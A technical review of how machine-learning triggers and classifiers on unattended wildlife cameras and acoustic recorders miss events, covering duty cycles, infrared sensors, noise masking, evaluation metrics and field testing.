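# Reliability of machine-learning classifiers on unattended outdoor sensors: noise, drift and missed events

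## How an unattended classifier works and where it can lose an event

Biologists, rangers and engineers leave microphones and cameras unattended outdoors for weeks or months to record things such as a bat flying past, a gunshot or an elephant walking towards a maize field. Many of these devices now run a classifier, a small trained model that takes a short piece of sound or a photograph and returns a label, such as "elephant", with a score. Depending on the result, the device keeps the recording, deletes it or sends somebody a message. An *event* is one real occurrence that the device's owners want to detect. A *clip* is the piece of sound, photograph or short burst of photographs that the classifier judges as one unit. One event can fill several clips, and most clips contain no event.

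### Why the model sits outdoors

Most of what an outdoor microphone records is of no interest to the people who installed it. In *TinyChirp*, Huang, Tousnakhoff and colleagues (2024) describe 30 to 40 recorders that have monitored the song of the corn bunting, a farmland bird, in Oxfordshire since 2022. Somebody has to check each recorder about every two weeks, mainly because its 128 GB card fills up, and less than 10% of the recorded time is useful. They estimate that the card could last about 18 weeks if the recorder stored only the useful audio. Their abstract gives 8 weeks for a battery charge, so on these figures the battery would run out well before the card filled up.

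Writing to a card uses energy, but so does running a model, so the energy savings are less clear. Ciapponi, Mannini and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Multi-Species Bird Classification on Low-Power Bioacoustic Loggers*, report 77 millijoules per classification on an AudioMoth, an open-source field recorder. In the TinyChirp tests, the neural network that used the least energy still needed about nine times as much as a plain filter that measures how much high-pitched sound a clip contains. Many designs therefore put a low-energy first test, the *trigger*, ahead of the classifier, and the trigger determines whether the device records anything or wakes the model. The choice of trigger also affects storage. Zabidi, Idris and Idris (2026), in *Ultra-Compact CNN Architectures for Tropical Bird Audio Detection on Microcontrollers*, project that replacing a simple frequency trigger with their detector,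 DrongoNet, would make a 32 GB card last about 45 days instead of 28.

Where a device reports from a place without mobile coverage, bandwidth largely determines whether it sends images or only labels. Whytock, Suijten and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time alerts from AI-enabled camera traps using the Iridium satellite network*, put the cost of sending one extremely compressed thumbnail at about two dollars. A label with a time and a position requires far less data.

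Some users also need results before anyone can collect the memory card. Weekly or monthly batches suit most ecological research, but *Two-Stage Wildlife Event Classification for Edge Deployment* (2026) lists cases where a warning has to come within seconds, such as polar bears in towns and elephants near railway lines. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) describes a Kenyan site where an elephant alert opens a valve on the water supply to a community well. A classifier also saves people from reading a notification every time something moves. *Mitigating human–wildlife conflict and monitoring endangered tigers* (2023) presents a camera that sends notifications only for the species of interest.

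An unattended sensor has nobody on site to change a low battery, clear a branch from in front of a lens, or notice that an animal passed without triggering an alert. *ZoionNET* (Vijay, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a sound and vibration sensor built to warn villages in the hills of southern India about elephants, at sites with no mains supply and "no practical maintenance schedule". Unattended sensors usually can't run large models either. *PolyChirp* (Duboisset, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) uses microcontrollers with a few hundred kilobytes of memory, too little for BirdNET, the main reference model for bird sound.

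### One event, step by step

A camera beside a forest path can detect an elephant only if the elephant comes within range, so someone has to decide whether the total used to measure missed events includes elephants that never do. Kays, Hody and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical evaluation of the spatial scale and detection process*, set 56 cameras 10 metres apart in a small patch of North Carolina forest and reconstructed the routes of passing animals from one camera to the next. An animal that entered the plot passed any given camera only 6% to 11% of the time. They treat detection as a chain of conditional probabilities and note that the chain could also start at the camera. That later starting point makes more sense for judging a device than for surveying a whole forest.

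Next the trigger has to fire, and the camera has to take its picture before the animal leaves the frame. Most wildlife cameras trigger when a sensor detects a warm body moving. White-tailed deer in the North Carolina plot triggered the cameras they passed 91% of the time, and 95% of those triggers produced a usable photograph, so about 86% of passes left a usable photograph. For gray foxes the figures were 42% and 70%, so about 29% of passes did. The fox figures are imprecise because they come from only 24 passes along four routes, and the routes were partly inferred. Losses on this scale also occur elsewhere. *A comparison of camera trap and permanent recording video camera efficiency* (2017) used permanent video to show that camera traps in wildlife underpasses missed 43% of mammals.

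The classifier turns each clip into a score, usually a number between 0 and 1. For sound, the device generally first converts the clip into an image of pitch against time. A high score means that the clip resembles the training examples for a label such as "elephant", but the score is not automatically the probability that an elephant is there. The device treats a clip as a detection if its score is above the *score threshold*. Zabidi and colleagues use 0.35 for the version of DrongoNet that they built for small recorders, while Trap Tracker RT, the alert software that Fergus describes, starts at 0.50 and lets each project choose a value per species. At a threshold of 0.50, a clip of an elephant that scores 0.48 raises no alert.

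Some devices smooth the scores before comparing them with a threshold. ZoionNET runs a light model around the clock on windows of sound 0.2 seconds long, one starting every 0.1 seconds, and wakes a second model that names the species only when a running average gets high enough:

s(t) = α × p(t) + (1 − α) × s(t − 1)

Here p(t) is the newest score, s(t) is the updated average, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the average responds. Suppose, with invented settings, that α is 0.2, the threshold is 0.5 and the average starts at zero. One window with a perfect score raises the average to 0.2, three in a row raise it to 0.488, and a fourth raises it above the threshold. A call would have to last about half a second to activate the second model, however clear it was. Vijay and colleagues chose the average because it filters out isolated false positives, but it also filters out isolated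 true positives.

A detection then has to reach somebody. An early version of Trap Tracker RT opened a photograph one second into a 40-second upload, found no animal in the unfinished file and sent no alert. A better classifier would not have helped, because most of the picture had not arrived. Outside wildlife work, *Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (2026) reports the share of radio packets delivered and the share of intrusions detected as separate figures, which is sensible because transmission can fail even when the classifier works. Finally, a person has to read the message while it is still useful, and a farmer who sees a 3 a.m. warning at 7 a.m. can do little to protect the maize.

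### What a mistake leaves behind

Whether anyone can find out about a lost event afterwards depends largely on what the device does with the clips that its classifier rejects.

Some systems keep every recording they make and add labels. Trap Tracker RT stores the original photographs alongside the annotated copies and a database of detections. If the model overlooks an animal, the system sends no alert, but the photograph is still in the folder, where a patient reviewer or a better model can find it later. False alarms stay there too. Events can still go unrecorded, because a camera with a motion trigger keeps only what set off the trigger, and a recorder on a *duty cycle*, a fixed pattern of recording and sleeping that saves power, has nothing from the hours when it slept. An event that left no recording is an *unobserved event*. Finding it requires a *reference recording*, an independent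 and more complete record of the same place and time, such as the permanent video in the underpasses.

TinyChirp, by contrast, discards what it rejects. The recorder first measures the high-pitched energy in a three-second clip and deletes the clip if there is too little. Otherwise, a neural network scores the clip, and the recorder saves it only if the network accepts it, although a power-saving setting lets the loudest clips skip the network. PolyChirp, a later system for several species at once, stores a clip when any species' score clears its threshold. Duboisset and colleagues note that a false negative "drops a window for good", whereas somebody can filter out a spurious clip later. They therefore set their thresholds to favour catching calls over avoiding false alarms, as do Zabidi and colleagues. This seems the right choice, but an expert who checks the card can still work out only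 what share of the stored clips are correct, not how many calls the recorder deleted.

A device that sends only a label leaves the least evidence for checking its decisions. A ZoionNET message is a few fields of text, such as the word "elephant" and a vibration reading, which a web service forwards to rangers as an SMS. The firmware reports strong shaking as an elephant and weaker shaking as a large cat, so a ranger who receives "elephant" cannot tell from the message whether an elephant shook the sensor. The absence of a message is even harder to interpret, because the forest may be empty, the sensor may have missed a herd or the battery may be flat. The remedy is to keep the clips on the device, even if it never transmits them. The camera that Whytock and colleagues tried in Gabon sent labels by satellite, but its photographs remained available for an expert to label later. ZoionNET also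 has a memory card, and if it held the audio behind each alert, somebody could fetch the card and at least check the alerts.

### Measuring the classifier

The usual measures all come from one table of counts. The invented figures below describe 1,000 clips with known correct labels.

| | Clip contains an event | Clip contains no event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reports a detection | 85 | 45 | 130 |
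| Classifier reports nothing | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all clips that contain an event, 100 of 1,000, or 10%. *Recall* is the share of clips with an event that the classifier detects, 85 of 100, or 85%. *Precision* is the share of detections that are correct, 85 of 130, or about 65%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of clips without an event that the classifier wrongly reports, 45 of 900, or 5%.

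People often confuse the last two. In this table, 5% of the empty clips cause a false alarm, but 35% of the alarms are false, and a ranger will mostly notice the second figure. The percentages differ so much because empty clips outnumber the others nine to one. If events were rarer, precision would be even lower.

Accuracy, the share of all clips that the classifier gets right, is 94% here, but a device that never reported anything would score 90%. Huang and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead for this reason, and they report precision and recall alongside it.

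Lowering the threshold moves clips from the bottom row to the top row, so recall and the false alarm rate can only rise or stay the same. Which error to accept depends on the consequences of each. Ghani, Baier and colleagues (2026), in *Twelve quick tips for applying deep learning to animal sounds*, recommend putting recall first when monitoring rare species, where a missed detection is unacceptable, and precision first for automated alerts that trigger expensive action. Elephant warnings partly fit both descriptions, so this advice doesn't settle which to put first.

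The recall in the table is measured per clip, but an owner usually cares about events. If errors were independent, a classifier that catches 85% of clips would miss both clips of a two-clip elephant call about 2% of the time (0.15 × 0.15). Errors are seldom independent, because wind or distance that spoils the first clip will often spoil the second, so recall per event is probably between 85% and 98%. A reported "recall of 85%" is therefore ambiguous unless the report states whether it was measured per clip or per event.

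### Multiplying the stages

The table starts with clips that already exist. To learn what share of real events reaches a person, one has to multiply the recalls of all the stages:

end-to-end recall = (share of events that trigger a recording) × (share of those that the classifier recognises) × (share of those that the device delivers)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 elephants pass within range of a set of devices and each passage counts as one event. If 70% trigger a recording, 700 remain. If the classifier recognises 85% of those, 595 remain. If 90% of the resulting alerts get through, about 536 elephants lead to a message somebody can read. End-to-end recall is just under 54%, although each stage kept at least 70% of the events that reached it.

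The stages need not be independent for this calculation to work, but each share must be a share of the events that passed the previous stage. This condition is easy to break because a trigger tends to let through large, close or loud events, which are also easier to classify. A recall measured on all kinds of events would therefore be the wrong number to use for the classifier's share. A recall measured on clean library recordings would also be wrong, and probably too high.

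Improving the trigger could raise the total more than perfecting the classifier. A perfect classifier would raise it from 536 to 630, while raising the trigger's share from 70% to 85% with the same classifier would raise it to about 650.

In the same example, the device's storage determines which misses a reviewer can find. A system that keeps every triggered clip has recordings of 700 of the 1,000 elephants. A reviewer checking every file would find the 105 that the classifier rejected and correctly conclude that it recognises 85% of the elephants recorded, but would not find the 300 that never triggered a recording. A device that discards rejected clips keeps 595, all of which its classifier recognised, so recall calculated from its card would be 100% regardless of the true figure. A device that sends only labels and stores nothing leaves about 536 messages and no recordings.

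Published accuracies mostly describe the middle stage alone. Vijay and colleagues report accuracies of 0.974 for ZoionNET's first model and 0.946 for its second. Both were measured on held-out audio from the same public sources as the training data, chiefly YouTube and Freesound. They expect accuracy to be lower in deployment, and they state that they collected no figures on delivery or missed alerts. Multiplying the two figures does not give a combined recall, because they are accuracies. Duboisset and colleagues report a recall of at least 0.97 for every bird detector in their main comparison, but the test clips come from curated sound libraries, and a clip counted as a target species only if BirdNET identified it with at least 92% confidence. They acknowledge that this favours loud, clear calls over the faint and overlapping ones common in real recordings.

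Fergus covers more of the chain than most studies. He tested the recommended model on 31,131 photographs from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, none of them from its training data, and it named the species correctly in about 90% of those he could score at species level. In separate bench tests, alerts went out about six seconds after an upload finished. But he used only photographs already labelled as showing an animal, so the test did not measure how often animals walked past without triggering a camera.

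## Choosing and testing the trigger

A trigger has to run constantly on very little power, so most triggers measure one simple property, such as loudness, the energy in one band of frequencies or a moving patch of warmth. The sensor misses any event that lacks that property.

False triggers can cause misses too, because they drain the battery. In *Is Low Power Enough?*, Lee, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) measured the energy a camera node needs to take a photograph, store it, run a detection model and send a cropped image by radio. They project that a node with a low-power processor and four AA batteries would run for 827 days at 10 captures a day and 89 days at 100. If ten animals a day pass such a camera, ninety false triggers a day would shorten its battery life by almost nine-tenths. These projections are optimistic, since they take standby power from the processor's datasheet and ignore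 the rest of the board. With a faster chip, the node used about a fifth of the energy per capture and would run for 381 days at 100 captures a day. It also finished each capture in 2.5 seconds instead of 25, which could prevent misses if the camera can't photograph a second animal while it is processing the first.

### Loudness and frequency

A loudness trigger starts a recording when the sound level rises above a set value. Many versions also require the sound to last for a minimum time, and keep the most recent sound in memory so that the recording includes the start of the event. The test needs hardly any computation. However, rain on the casing can easily be louder than a distant gunshot, and any threshold low enough to detect the gunshot will then also be triggered by the rain.

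Measuring the loudness of a single frequency band helps if the event has a characteristic pitch. The usual method on small recorders is the *Goertzel filter*, which calculates the energy near one frequency without analysing all the others. Prince, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Deploying Acoustic Detection Algorithms on Low-Cost, Open-Source Acoustic Sensors for Environmental Monitoring*, set out the version they used. The recorder takes a window of L sound samples, s(1) to s(L), and calculates a running value y for each:

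y(j) = h(j) × s(j) + c × y(j − 1) − y(j − 2), where c = 2 cos(2πf / fs)

Here f is the target frequency, fs is the number of samples per second, and y starts at zero. The weight h(j) fades out the two ends of the window, because an abrupt cut would spread energy into other frequencies. After the last sample, the energy near the target frequency is:

m = y(L)² + y(L − 1)² − c × y(L) × y(L − 1)

Without further input, the recurrence makes y oscillate at frequency f. Sound at that frequency stays in step with the oscillation and makes it grow, while sound at other frequencies drifts in and out of step and mostly cancels out. The recorder has to store only two earlier values of y, and c and the weights can be computed in advance.

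A narrower band needs a longer window. Prince and colleagues calculate the window length in samples as L = 4 × fs / B, where fs is the sampling rate and B is the bandwidth. At 250,000 samples a second, a band 4 kHz wide needs 250 samples, which they round up to 256, or about a millisecond of sound. If this filter is centred on 60 kHz, it will miss a bat that calls only at 45 kHz, and insect sound at 60 kHz can trigger it.

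### Three detectors from 2019

Prince and colleagues built detectors for bats, cicadas and gunshots on AudioMoth recorders before useful neural networks would fit on such hardware. The best network they tried for gunshots took up 61.3 MB, but the recorder had 256 KB of program memory.

The bat detector records 512 milliseconds of sound, divides it into 500 windows and computes a filter result for each. A bat call lasts only about 5 milliseconds, so background noise would dominate an average over the whole recording. The detector takes the median of five neighbouring results, compares it with a threshold, moves along by half that width and repeats. A call fills about five windows and raises the median, but a click that fills one window doesn't. The width has to suit the length of the call, because with 15 results in each median, more than half are background noise and the detector misses calls.

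On 238 recordings of soprano pipistrelles and background noise, the detector found 93% of the recordings with bats, and 99% of its detections were correct. Prince and colleagues attribute this to the lack of other sounds at the bats' call frequency in their data. The test also left out the two seconds of sleep between listening periods, which is the part of the design most likely to miss a bat.

The recorder listens for 0.512 seconds in a cycle that Prince and colleagues put at about 2.5 seconds. An event of T seconds overlaps a listening period if it starts at any point from T seconds before the period begins until the period ends. For events that start at random times:

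chance of overlap = min(1, (T + 0.512) / 2.5)

A single 5-millisecond call has a chance of 0.517 / 2.5, or about 21%, of overlapping a sample. For a bat pass lasting one second, the chance is 1.512 / 2.5, or about 60%, and only passes of about two seconds or more are certain to overlap one. The real chances for the call and the one-second pass are about 19% and 54%, because the deployed recorders also spent 276 milliseconds analysing each sample, which lengthened the cycle to about 2.8 seconds.

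A pass that overlaps a listening period can also be missed, because a pass consists of short calls with silence between them. Even if the filter detected 93% of the one-second passes that overlapped a listening period, it would detect only about half of all one-second passes.

In return, Prince and colleagues calculate that the device lasts about 16 nights on AAA batteries, compared with about three for one that records continuously. From the currents they report, a recorder that ran the same filter without sleeping would last roughly four nights, so most of the saving comes from the sleep rather than the filter.

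The Zoological Society of London tried 20 of these recorders for three nights around the only known roost of the Cuban greater funnel-eared bat. Eighteen returned data, with 25 hours of recordings of the bat, compared with the 729 hours that recording all night would have produced. The team had much less to listen to, but without a continuous recording for comparison, they could not count the passes the recorders missed.

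Long events suit a duty cycle better. The New Forest cicada sings for about 30 seconds at a time. The cicada detector listens for 0.17 seconds and sleeps for 5, so it checks at least five times during a song. If each check had a 50% chance of detecting the song (an illustrative figure) and the checks were independent, the chance of detecting it at least once in five checks would be 97%. The checks are not fully independent, since a cicada too far away to be detected by the first will usually be too far away for the fifth.

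Those repeated chances allowed Prince and colleagues to choose a strict threshold, with a false alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, they expected about 60 false recordings in an eight-hour day and a battery life of 179 days. At 5%, the batteries would have lasted 48 days, about half the three-month season.

Wind was the main source of confusion, because it makes noise at the cicada's 14 kHz. It also makes noise at 8 kHz, where the cicada is almost silent. The detector therefore runs a filter at each frequency, divides the 14 kHz result by the 8 kHz result and records only if the median of 64 such ratios is high. A cicada singing in a strong gust would also produce a low ratio, so this test probably misses some songs on windy days.

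On recordings from Slovenia, where the species is common enough to record, the detector found 96% of the clips with a cicada and raised no false alarms. Prince and colleagues then placed 87 recorders in the New Forest for three months in 2016, and fewer in 2017 and 2018, and found no cicadas. This is some evidence that the species is absent there, particularly since the recorders' ranges overlapped. The evidence would be stronger if someone had played cicada song in the New Forest and counted how often the recorders responded.

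A recorder has only one chance to capture a gunshot, so the third detector runs continuously through the night. It analyzes two adjoining blocks of sound, about four seconds in total, then moves forward by one block. Each block is analyzed twice, so a shot that crosses the boundary between two blocks appears whole in one of the pairs. The recorder saves the sound already in memory, because a recording started after the detection would contain only the silence after the shot.

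Frequency alone can't separate a shot from an insect, so the detector also tracks how the sound changes over time. Filters at 400, 1,200 and 2,000 Hz supply measurements to a hidden Markov model, which calculates the sequence of states most likely to have produced them. The possible states are a first impulse, its decay, a fading tail, noise and silence. The detector saves the recording only if the sequence includes the impulse, the decay and the tail.

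Prince and colleagues tested their gunshot detector by firing shotguns at known distances in the forests of Belize. The first version detected about 57% of shots at up to 800 metres. For a later version with a better noise model, they report 84% within 500 metres, although the counts in their table add up to 119 of 151, or 79%. Detection fell sharply with distance, from 67 of 68 shots within 300 metres to 23 of 49 at 500 metres. Terrain also mattered, since the recorders detected none of 21 shots at 800 metres but 9 of 13 at 900.

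On a separate set of recorded clips, the false alarm rate was 8%, or about 145 false recordings an hour. Prince and colleagues acknowledge that this rate would make the trigger useless for live alerts. It is tolerable when someone checks the recorder's memory card later.

### Small neural networks as gates

A neural network can analyse many frequencies at once and track how they change. *BAD* (Ciapponi, Martinez Balvanera and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bat Activity Detector that needs only 17.2 KB of program memory on a newer processor. The device turns 100 milliseconds of sound into an image of frequency against time, subtracts a running estimate of the background, and runs a network that labels the clip "bat" or "non-bat".

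They compared it with a loudness trigger and a set of Goertzel filters covering 20 to 90 kHz. The test used 10,000 clips from British sites that had supplied no training data, and about 5% of the clips contained a bat. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Trigger | Recall per clip | False alarm rate | Bat clips caught, of about 513 | Other clips recorded, of about 9,487 |
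|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness | 85.0% | 76.0% | 436 | 7,210 |
| Goertzel filters | 36.1% | 19.7% | 185 | 1,869 |
| Neural network | 65.3% | 0.6% | 335 | 56 |

The loudness trigger detected the most bats, but only by also recording three-quarters of all other sounds. The network detected more bats than the Goertzel filters and gave fewer false alarms. Precision rose about ninefold. Ciapponi and colleagues report a gain of more than 33 times, but that figure is the ratio of the two false alarm rates.

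The network still missed about a third of the clips with bats, partly because the researchers set each trigger's threshold using a score that weights precision above recall. They favored precision because false triggers waste energy. When half the test clips contained bats, the same scoring rule led to a looser threshold, and the network caught 87% of bat clips with a false alarm rate of 3.9%. A team surveying a rare bat might prefer that setting. Recall should also be higher per pass than per clip.

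The Goertzel filters did far worse here than in Prince and colleagues' bat test, but the tests had little in common. Prince and colleagues tuned one filter to a species with a strong 60 kHz tone and tested it against ordinary background noise. The newer study covered many kinds of call, and half of its non-bat material was sounds that people mistake for bats, such as begging owl chicks, dormice and crickets. Its false alarm rates are therefore probably higher than a quiet site would produce, though a site with many crickets might produce rates closer to those in the study.

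Nobody has yet tried this detector in the field, but Ciapponi and colleagues plan trials once new recorder hardware is available. They should check its timing, because the device takes 104 milliseconds to process 100 milliseconds of sound. They say that buffering prevents any loss. A buffer can absorb a temporary delay, but a device that always ran 4% slow would fall more than two minutes behind every hour. The device could keep up if it prepared one clip (74 milliseconds) while its accelerator ran the network on the previous one (30 milliseconds). Testing it on several hours of uninterrupted sound would show whether it keeps up.

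A better trigger doesn't always save energy either. Zabidi and colleagues cite measurements by Benhamadi and colleagues (2026) on an AudioMoth recorder that lasted 210 hours when it recorded everything. Its built-in Goertzel trigger gave no net gain, because 29% of its detections were false and the recorder still wrote them to the card. A neural trigger that first converted sound into a spectrogram added only 6 hours, while one that worked on the raw waveform added 31.

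In the elephant sensor ZoionNET, a small network wakes a larger one to save energy. Vijay and colleagues have not measured the current in each state or the battery life, so the saving is unknown. The network also has no signal to detect when an elephant walks past quietly. The vibration switch is meant to catch such animals, but nobody has published a test of it.

### Infrared sensors

Almost all commercial wildlife cameras use a *passive infrared sensor*, according to guidelines from WWF (2019). A lens focuses heat radiation from the area in front of the camera onto heat-sensitive crystals, and the camera triggers when the radiation reaching one crystal changes relative to another. An animal must therefore be moving and differ in temperature from its background. A sleeping deer will not trigger the camera, nor will a lizard running over a rock of the same temperature. *How camera traps work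 and how to work them* describes target detection as the weak point of camera traps and recommends positioning them so that animals move across the detection zone.

Published explanations of passive infrared sensors are often unclear or misleading, as Welbourne, Claridge and colleagues (2016) point out in *How do passive infrared triggered camera traps operate*. For example, sources differ on the temperature difference the sensors need. Hobbs and Brehme (2017), in *An improved camera trap for amphibians, reptiles, small mammals, and large invertebrates*, say that an animal must typically be 2.7 °C warmer than its surroundings. Randler and Kalb (2018), in *Distance and size matters*, cite a required difference of 4 to 5 °C. Newey, Davidson and colleagues (2015), in *Limitations of recreational camera traps for wildlife management and conservation research*, say that the sensors work best when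 the difference is above 5 °C and poorly when it is below. *A Structured Review of Fixed and Multimodal Sensing Techniques for Bat Monitoring* (2025) instead calls the sensors ineffective when the surroundings are above 35 °C.

The figures in all four come from earlier publications. They may disagree partly because some are for the smallest difference that can work and others are for the difference that works well.

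Hobbs and Brehme's own bench test suggests that there is no sharp minimum temperature difference for detection. They moved fur-covered wooden shapes of three sizes past two cameras 1.5 metres away, with the infrared sensors at high sensitivity. Excluding the fastest runs, the cameras detected 10% of targets at room temperature, 15% of those 3 °C warmer and 53% of those 14 °C warmer, so a target just above the supposed 2.7 °C minimum was still usually missed. The cameras caught about half of the targets moving at 20 centimetres a second, but very few at 1 centimetre a second. At a metre a second they photographed none, because the target had left the frame before the camera was ready.

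Increasing the trigger's sensitivity helps detect small animals. *Improving Terrestrial Squamate Surveys with Camera-Trap Programming and Hardware Modifications* cites a study in which cameras on a lower setting detected fewer small mammals. Higher sensitivity also causes more false triggers from moving vegetation, rain and reflected heat.

Newey and colleagues used mid-range cameras to watch deer carcasses in the Scottish mountains. Depending on the camera, between 36% and 99% of the photographs showed no animal. At one carcass, two cameras of the same model watched the same spot. One took 32 photographs, nine with animals, and the other took 2,459, three with animals. Batteries that should have lasted up to a year ran out in about three days when a camera took 10,000 or more photographs a day. The cameras took no photographs inside dark boxes, so something at the site probably triggered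 them, perhaps wind moving the plants or the posts.

To count misses, the team pointed motion-triggered cameras at a block of sheep feed 4 metres away, alongside a camera that took a photograph every two minutes. Clock errors and other faults ruined most of the comparison and left only three usable six-hour trials. In short grass, the timed camera recorded 95 sheep "visits" and the motion-triggered camera caught 30 of them, missing 68%. In tall heather, motion-triggered cameras at two heights missed 62% and 49%.

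These figures are alarming for an animal as large as a sheep at such close range, but they may overstate the number of sheep missed. The "visits" appear to be frames, taken every two minutes, that show a sheep, and a frame counted as caught only if the other camera fired within about 20 seconds of it. A sheep that triggered the camera on arrival and then stood eating for six minutes could count as one success and two misses. The researchers could not identify the cause of the misses, but they suspect that snow and water on the fleeces hid some of the animals' warmth.

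### Replacing the infrared sensor

Hobbs and Brehme instead used a narrow beam of invisible light that triggers the camera when an animal interrupts it. In their bench test it caught every slow and medium-speed target at every temperature. It failed with targets moving at a metre a second, as the infrared cameras did, because it used the same slow cameras. The beam spans at most 36 centimetres, so fences have to steer animals towards it. At two salamander sites, 30% and 38% of its photographs were blank.

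*A Smart Camera Trap for Detection of Endotherms and Ectotherms* (Corva, Semianiw and colleagues, 2022) describes a camera that does not rely on heat to trigger recording. It films continuously, compares every tenth frame with a model of the background and starts saving when enough pixels change. In the laboratory it detected 43 of 44 movements, but the target was a plastic object that moved for five minutes at a time, which is much easier to detect than a lizard darting through the frame. In the Australian bush, 27 cameras saved 85,870 videos, of which 423 showed reptiles, amphibians or arthropods. Each unit needed a 100-watt solar panel.

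A timer is the simplest replacement. If an animal stays in view for T seconds and the camera takes a photograph every P seconds, the chance of photographing it is min(1, T / P), which is the duty-cycle formula with a listening time of almost zero. An animal in view for 10 seconds has a one-in-six chance of being photographed if the camera takes a photograph every minute. That rate produces 1,440 photographs a day, and Hobbs and Brehme mention a salamander study in which a timer took over a million photographs, fewer than 2,000 of which showed an animal. A timer's great advantage for studying misses is that it takes photographs whatever the temperature or wind. Newey and colleagues note that it also leaves a record of when the camera was working.

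### Reading a file too early

In a system that sends photographs to a computer, the arrival of a file triggers the classifier. The early version of Trap Tracker RT failed when it opened a file before it had finished uploading, and it gave no sign of the failure.

Fergus fixed this by having the software look for new files every 10 seconds and wait until a file's size has stayed the same for 5 seconds. For JPEG photographs, it also waits for the marker that ends a complete file, because an unfinished file can pass the size check if its upload stalls. In one bench test, Fergus paused an upload for 20 seconds to create this situation. With both checks in place, the alert went out about 6 seconds after the upload finished.

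If the end of a photograph never arrives, the software waits 300 seconds and then processes what it has, so that one failed upload can't block the queue. This is sensible, but it could still cause the original fault, though less often. These files should at least be listed for someone to check, because a "no animal found" result may be based on only part of the photograph.

### Bench tests and field tests

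People usually check a newly installed camera by walking past it to see whether it takes a picture. This catches a camera that points the wrong way, but a person is a large, warm target and may trigger a camera that would miss a fox.

A bench test should use targets that resemble the real events, at the settings planned for the field. Camera tests should vary the target's size, speed and temperature, as Hobbs and Brehme did. Recorder tests should play calls at several volumes, both alone and over the sounds of wind, rain and the animals most likely to be mistaken for the target. The tester should count misses and false alarms separately. If the device sleeps, the tester should start the calls at random times, because playing them only when the device is awake hides the losses from the duty cycle. The results should then roughly match the overlap formula, after allowing for the trigger's own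 misses.

Bench tests can also measure how much current the device draws while it sleeps, listens, analyses and records. Combined with a realistic number of false triggers, these figures give a useful estimate of battery life. An overnight run with continuous input will show whether the processor falls behind, and two events in quick succession will show how long after the first the device is unable to detect another. Any system that waits for files should be tested with slow, stalled and broken uploads, which Trap Tracker RT eventually encountered.

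Testing the trigger in the field requires something to compare it with, such as a timed camera, a continuous recorder or a set of staged events. Clock drift can easily spoil the comparison. Newey and colleagues set their clocks to within 3 seconds of one another, but the clocks drifted apart at changing rates, and matching photographs with weather records took about 14 hours per 1,000 images. A clap or a wave that every device records at the start and end of the trial would make the drift much easier to correct. The trial should include bad weather and the hottest part of the day, and preferably two identical devices side by side, given what happened at the carcass.

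Staged events are useful because their timing is known, but a test needs enough of them. Prince and colleagues' recorders detected all 12 shots fired from 100 metres, yet a detector that caught only 78% of shots would still get 12 out of 12 about one time in twenty. Varying the distance is also worth the effort, because the results can help decide where to put the devices. In similar forest, someone who wanted to hear nearly every shot would do better to keep every point within 300 metres of a recorder than to rely on the average for 500 metres.

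## Testing the model against the noise and background of its site

Even when the trigger works, the classifier has to recognise the event among everything else in the clip. A model that scored well on its developers' test data can fail at a new site because noise masks the event, local sounds or objects resemble it, or the model has learned the backgrounds of its training sites along with the events. *Site shift* is the general term for a difference in conditions between the training data and the installation site. The remedy depends on which problem a site has. Moving a microphone away from a stream, for example, reduces masking but does not help a model distinguish a leopard from a cheetah.

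### Noise that masks the event

In open air, the level of a sound falls by about 6 decibels (dB) each time the distance from its source doubles. If an event has a level of L at one metre, its level at r metres is L − 20 × log10(r). Suppose the classifier needs this level to exceed the background noise, N, by at least D decibels. The greatest distance in metres at which it can detect the event is then:

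R = 10^((L − N − D) / 20)

If the noise level N rises by 6 dB, the detection distance R shrinks by a factor of 10^(6/20), or almost exactly 2. The recorder covers a circle of area πR², so halving the distance cuts the area by three-quarters. In the Belize gunshot trials, the recorders detected nearly every shot within 300 metres, a circle of about 28 hectares. According to the formula, 6 dB more noise would reduce that to 150 metres and 7 hectares.

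The calculation assumes that sound spreads evenly from a small source, that air and vegetation absorb none of it, that every event is equally loud and that the noise has the same pitch as the event. It also assumes that the classifier needs the same margin D in any kind of noise. Few sites meet all these conditions. Forest absorbs sound, so the level falls by more than 6 dB per doubling of distance, and extra noise shortens the detection range by less than the formula predicts. The low rumble of a lorry may not affect a bat detector, because bats call at a much higher pitch.

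Noise can reduce detection range more under water. Hyer, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Robust real-time detection of right whale upcalls using neural networks*, describe a small network for a buoy that listens for the rising contact call of the North Atlantic right whale, a species with about 372 animals left. To estimate the buoy's range, they use a formula for the sea off Maryland with a coefficient of 16.1 instead of 20. Under this formula, six more decibels of noise reduce the detection distance to 42% and the area to 18% of their previous values. They estimate a range of about 5 km in average noise, up to 25 km in quiet water and less than 1 km at the noisiest times.

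A better classifier can recover some of the detection range lost to noise. Hyer and colleagues inserted whale calls into noise from recorders moored on the seabed. The network detected half the calls at a signal-to-noise ratio 5.5 dB lower than an older detector needed, which roughly doubles the range. These ranges are theoretical because the calls were inserted into the noise, and a drifting buoy picks up more noise than a moored recorder.

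Masking also affects how to interpret a night without detections. A recorder that detects no gunshots during a gale may have covered only a small part of its usual area. Recall averaged over all weather does not show this loss of coverage, so a site test should report recall separately for windy and calm hours.

Cameras have a similar limit that depends on how many pixels an animal fills. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026) reviews 201 studies of automated camera-trap analysis. One study, in Arctic tundra, tested MegaDetector, a widely used model that detects animals without identifying their species. The model found no animals smaller than 60 pixels or farther than 222 metres away. People checking by eye found animals as small as 4 pixels and as far away as 2.5 km.

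### Local sounds and animals that resemble the event

A quiet site can still cause many false alarms. Hyer and colleagues chose a score threshold that averaged five false alarms an hour in recordings from the Gulf of St. Lawrence in Canada, then applied it at six sites along the US east coast. The buoy version of the model gave 0.03 false alarms an hour on Georges Bank and 13.5 off Massachusetts and Rhode Island.

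They attribute the high rate of false alarms to humpback whales, which also make rising calls in that frequency range. A model that used longer recordings could recognise humpback song from its context, but this one classifies three seconds of sound at a time. Its recall was 93% at the site with the most false alarms, so testing it only on right whale calls would not have exposed the problem.

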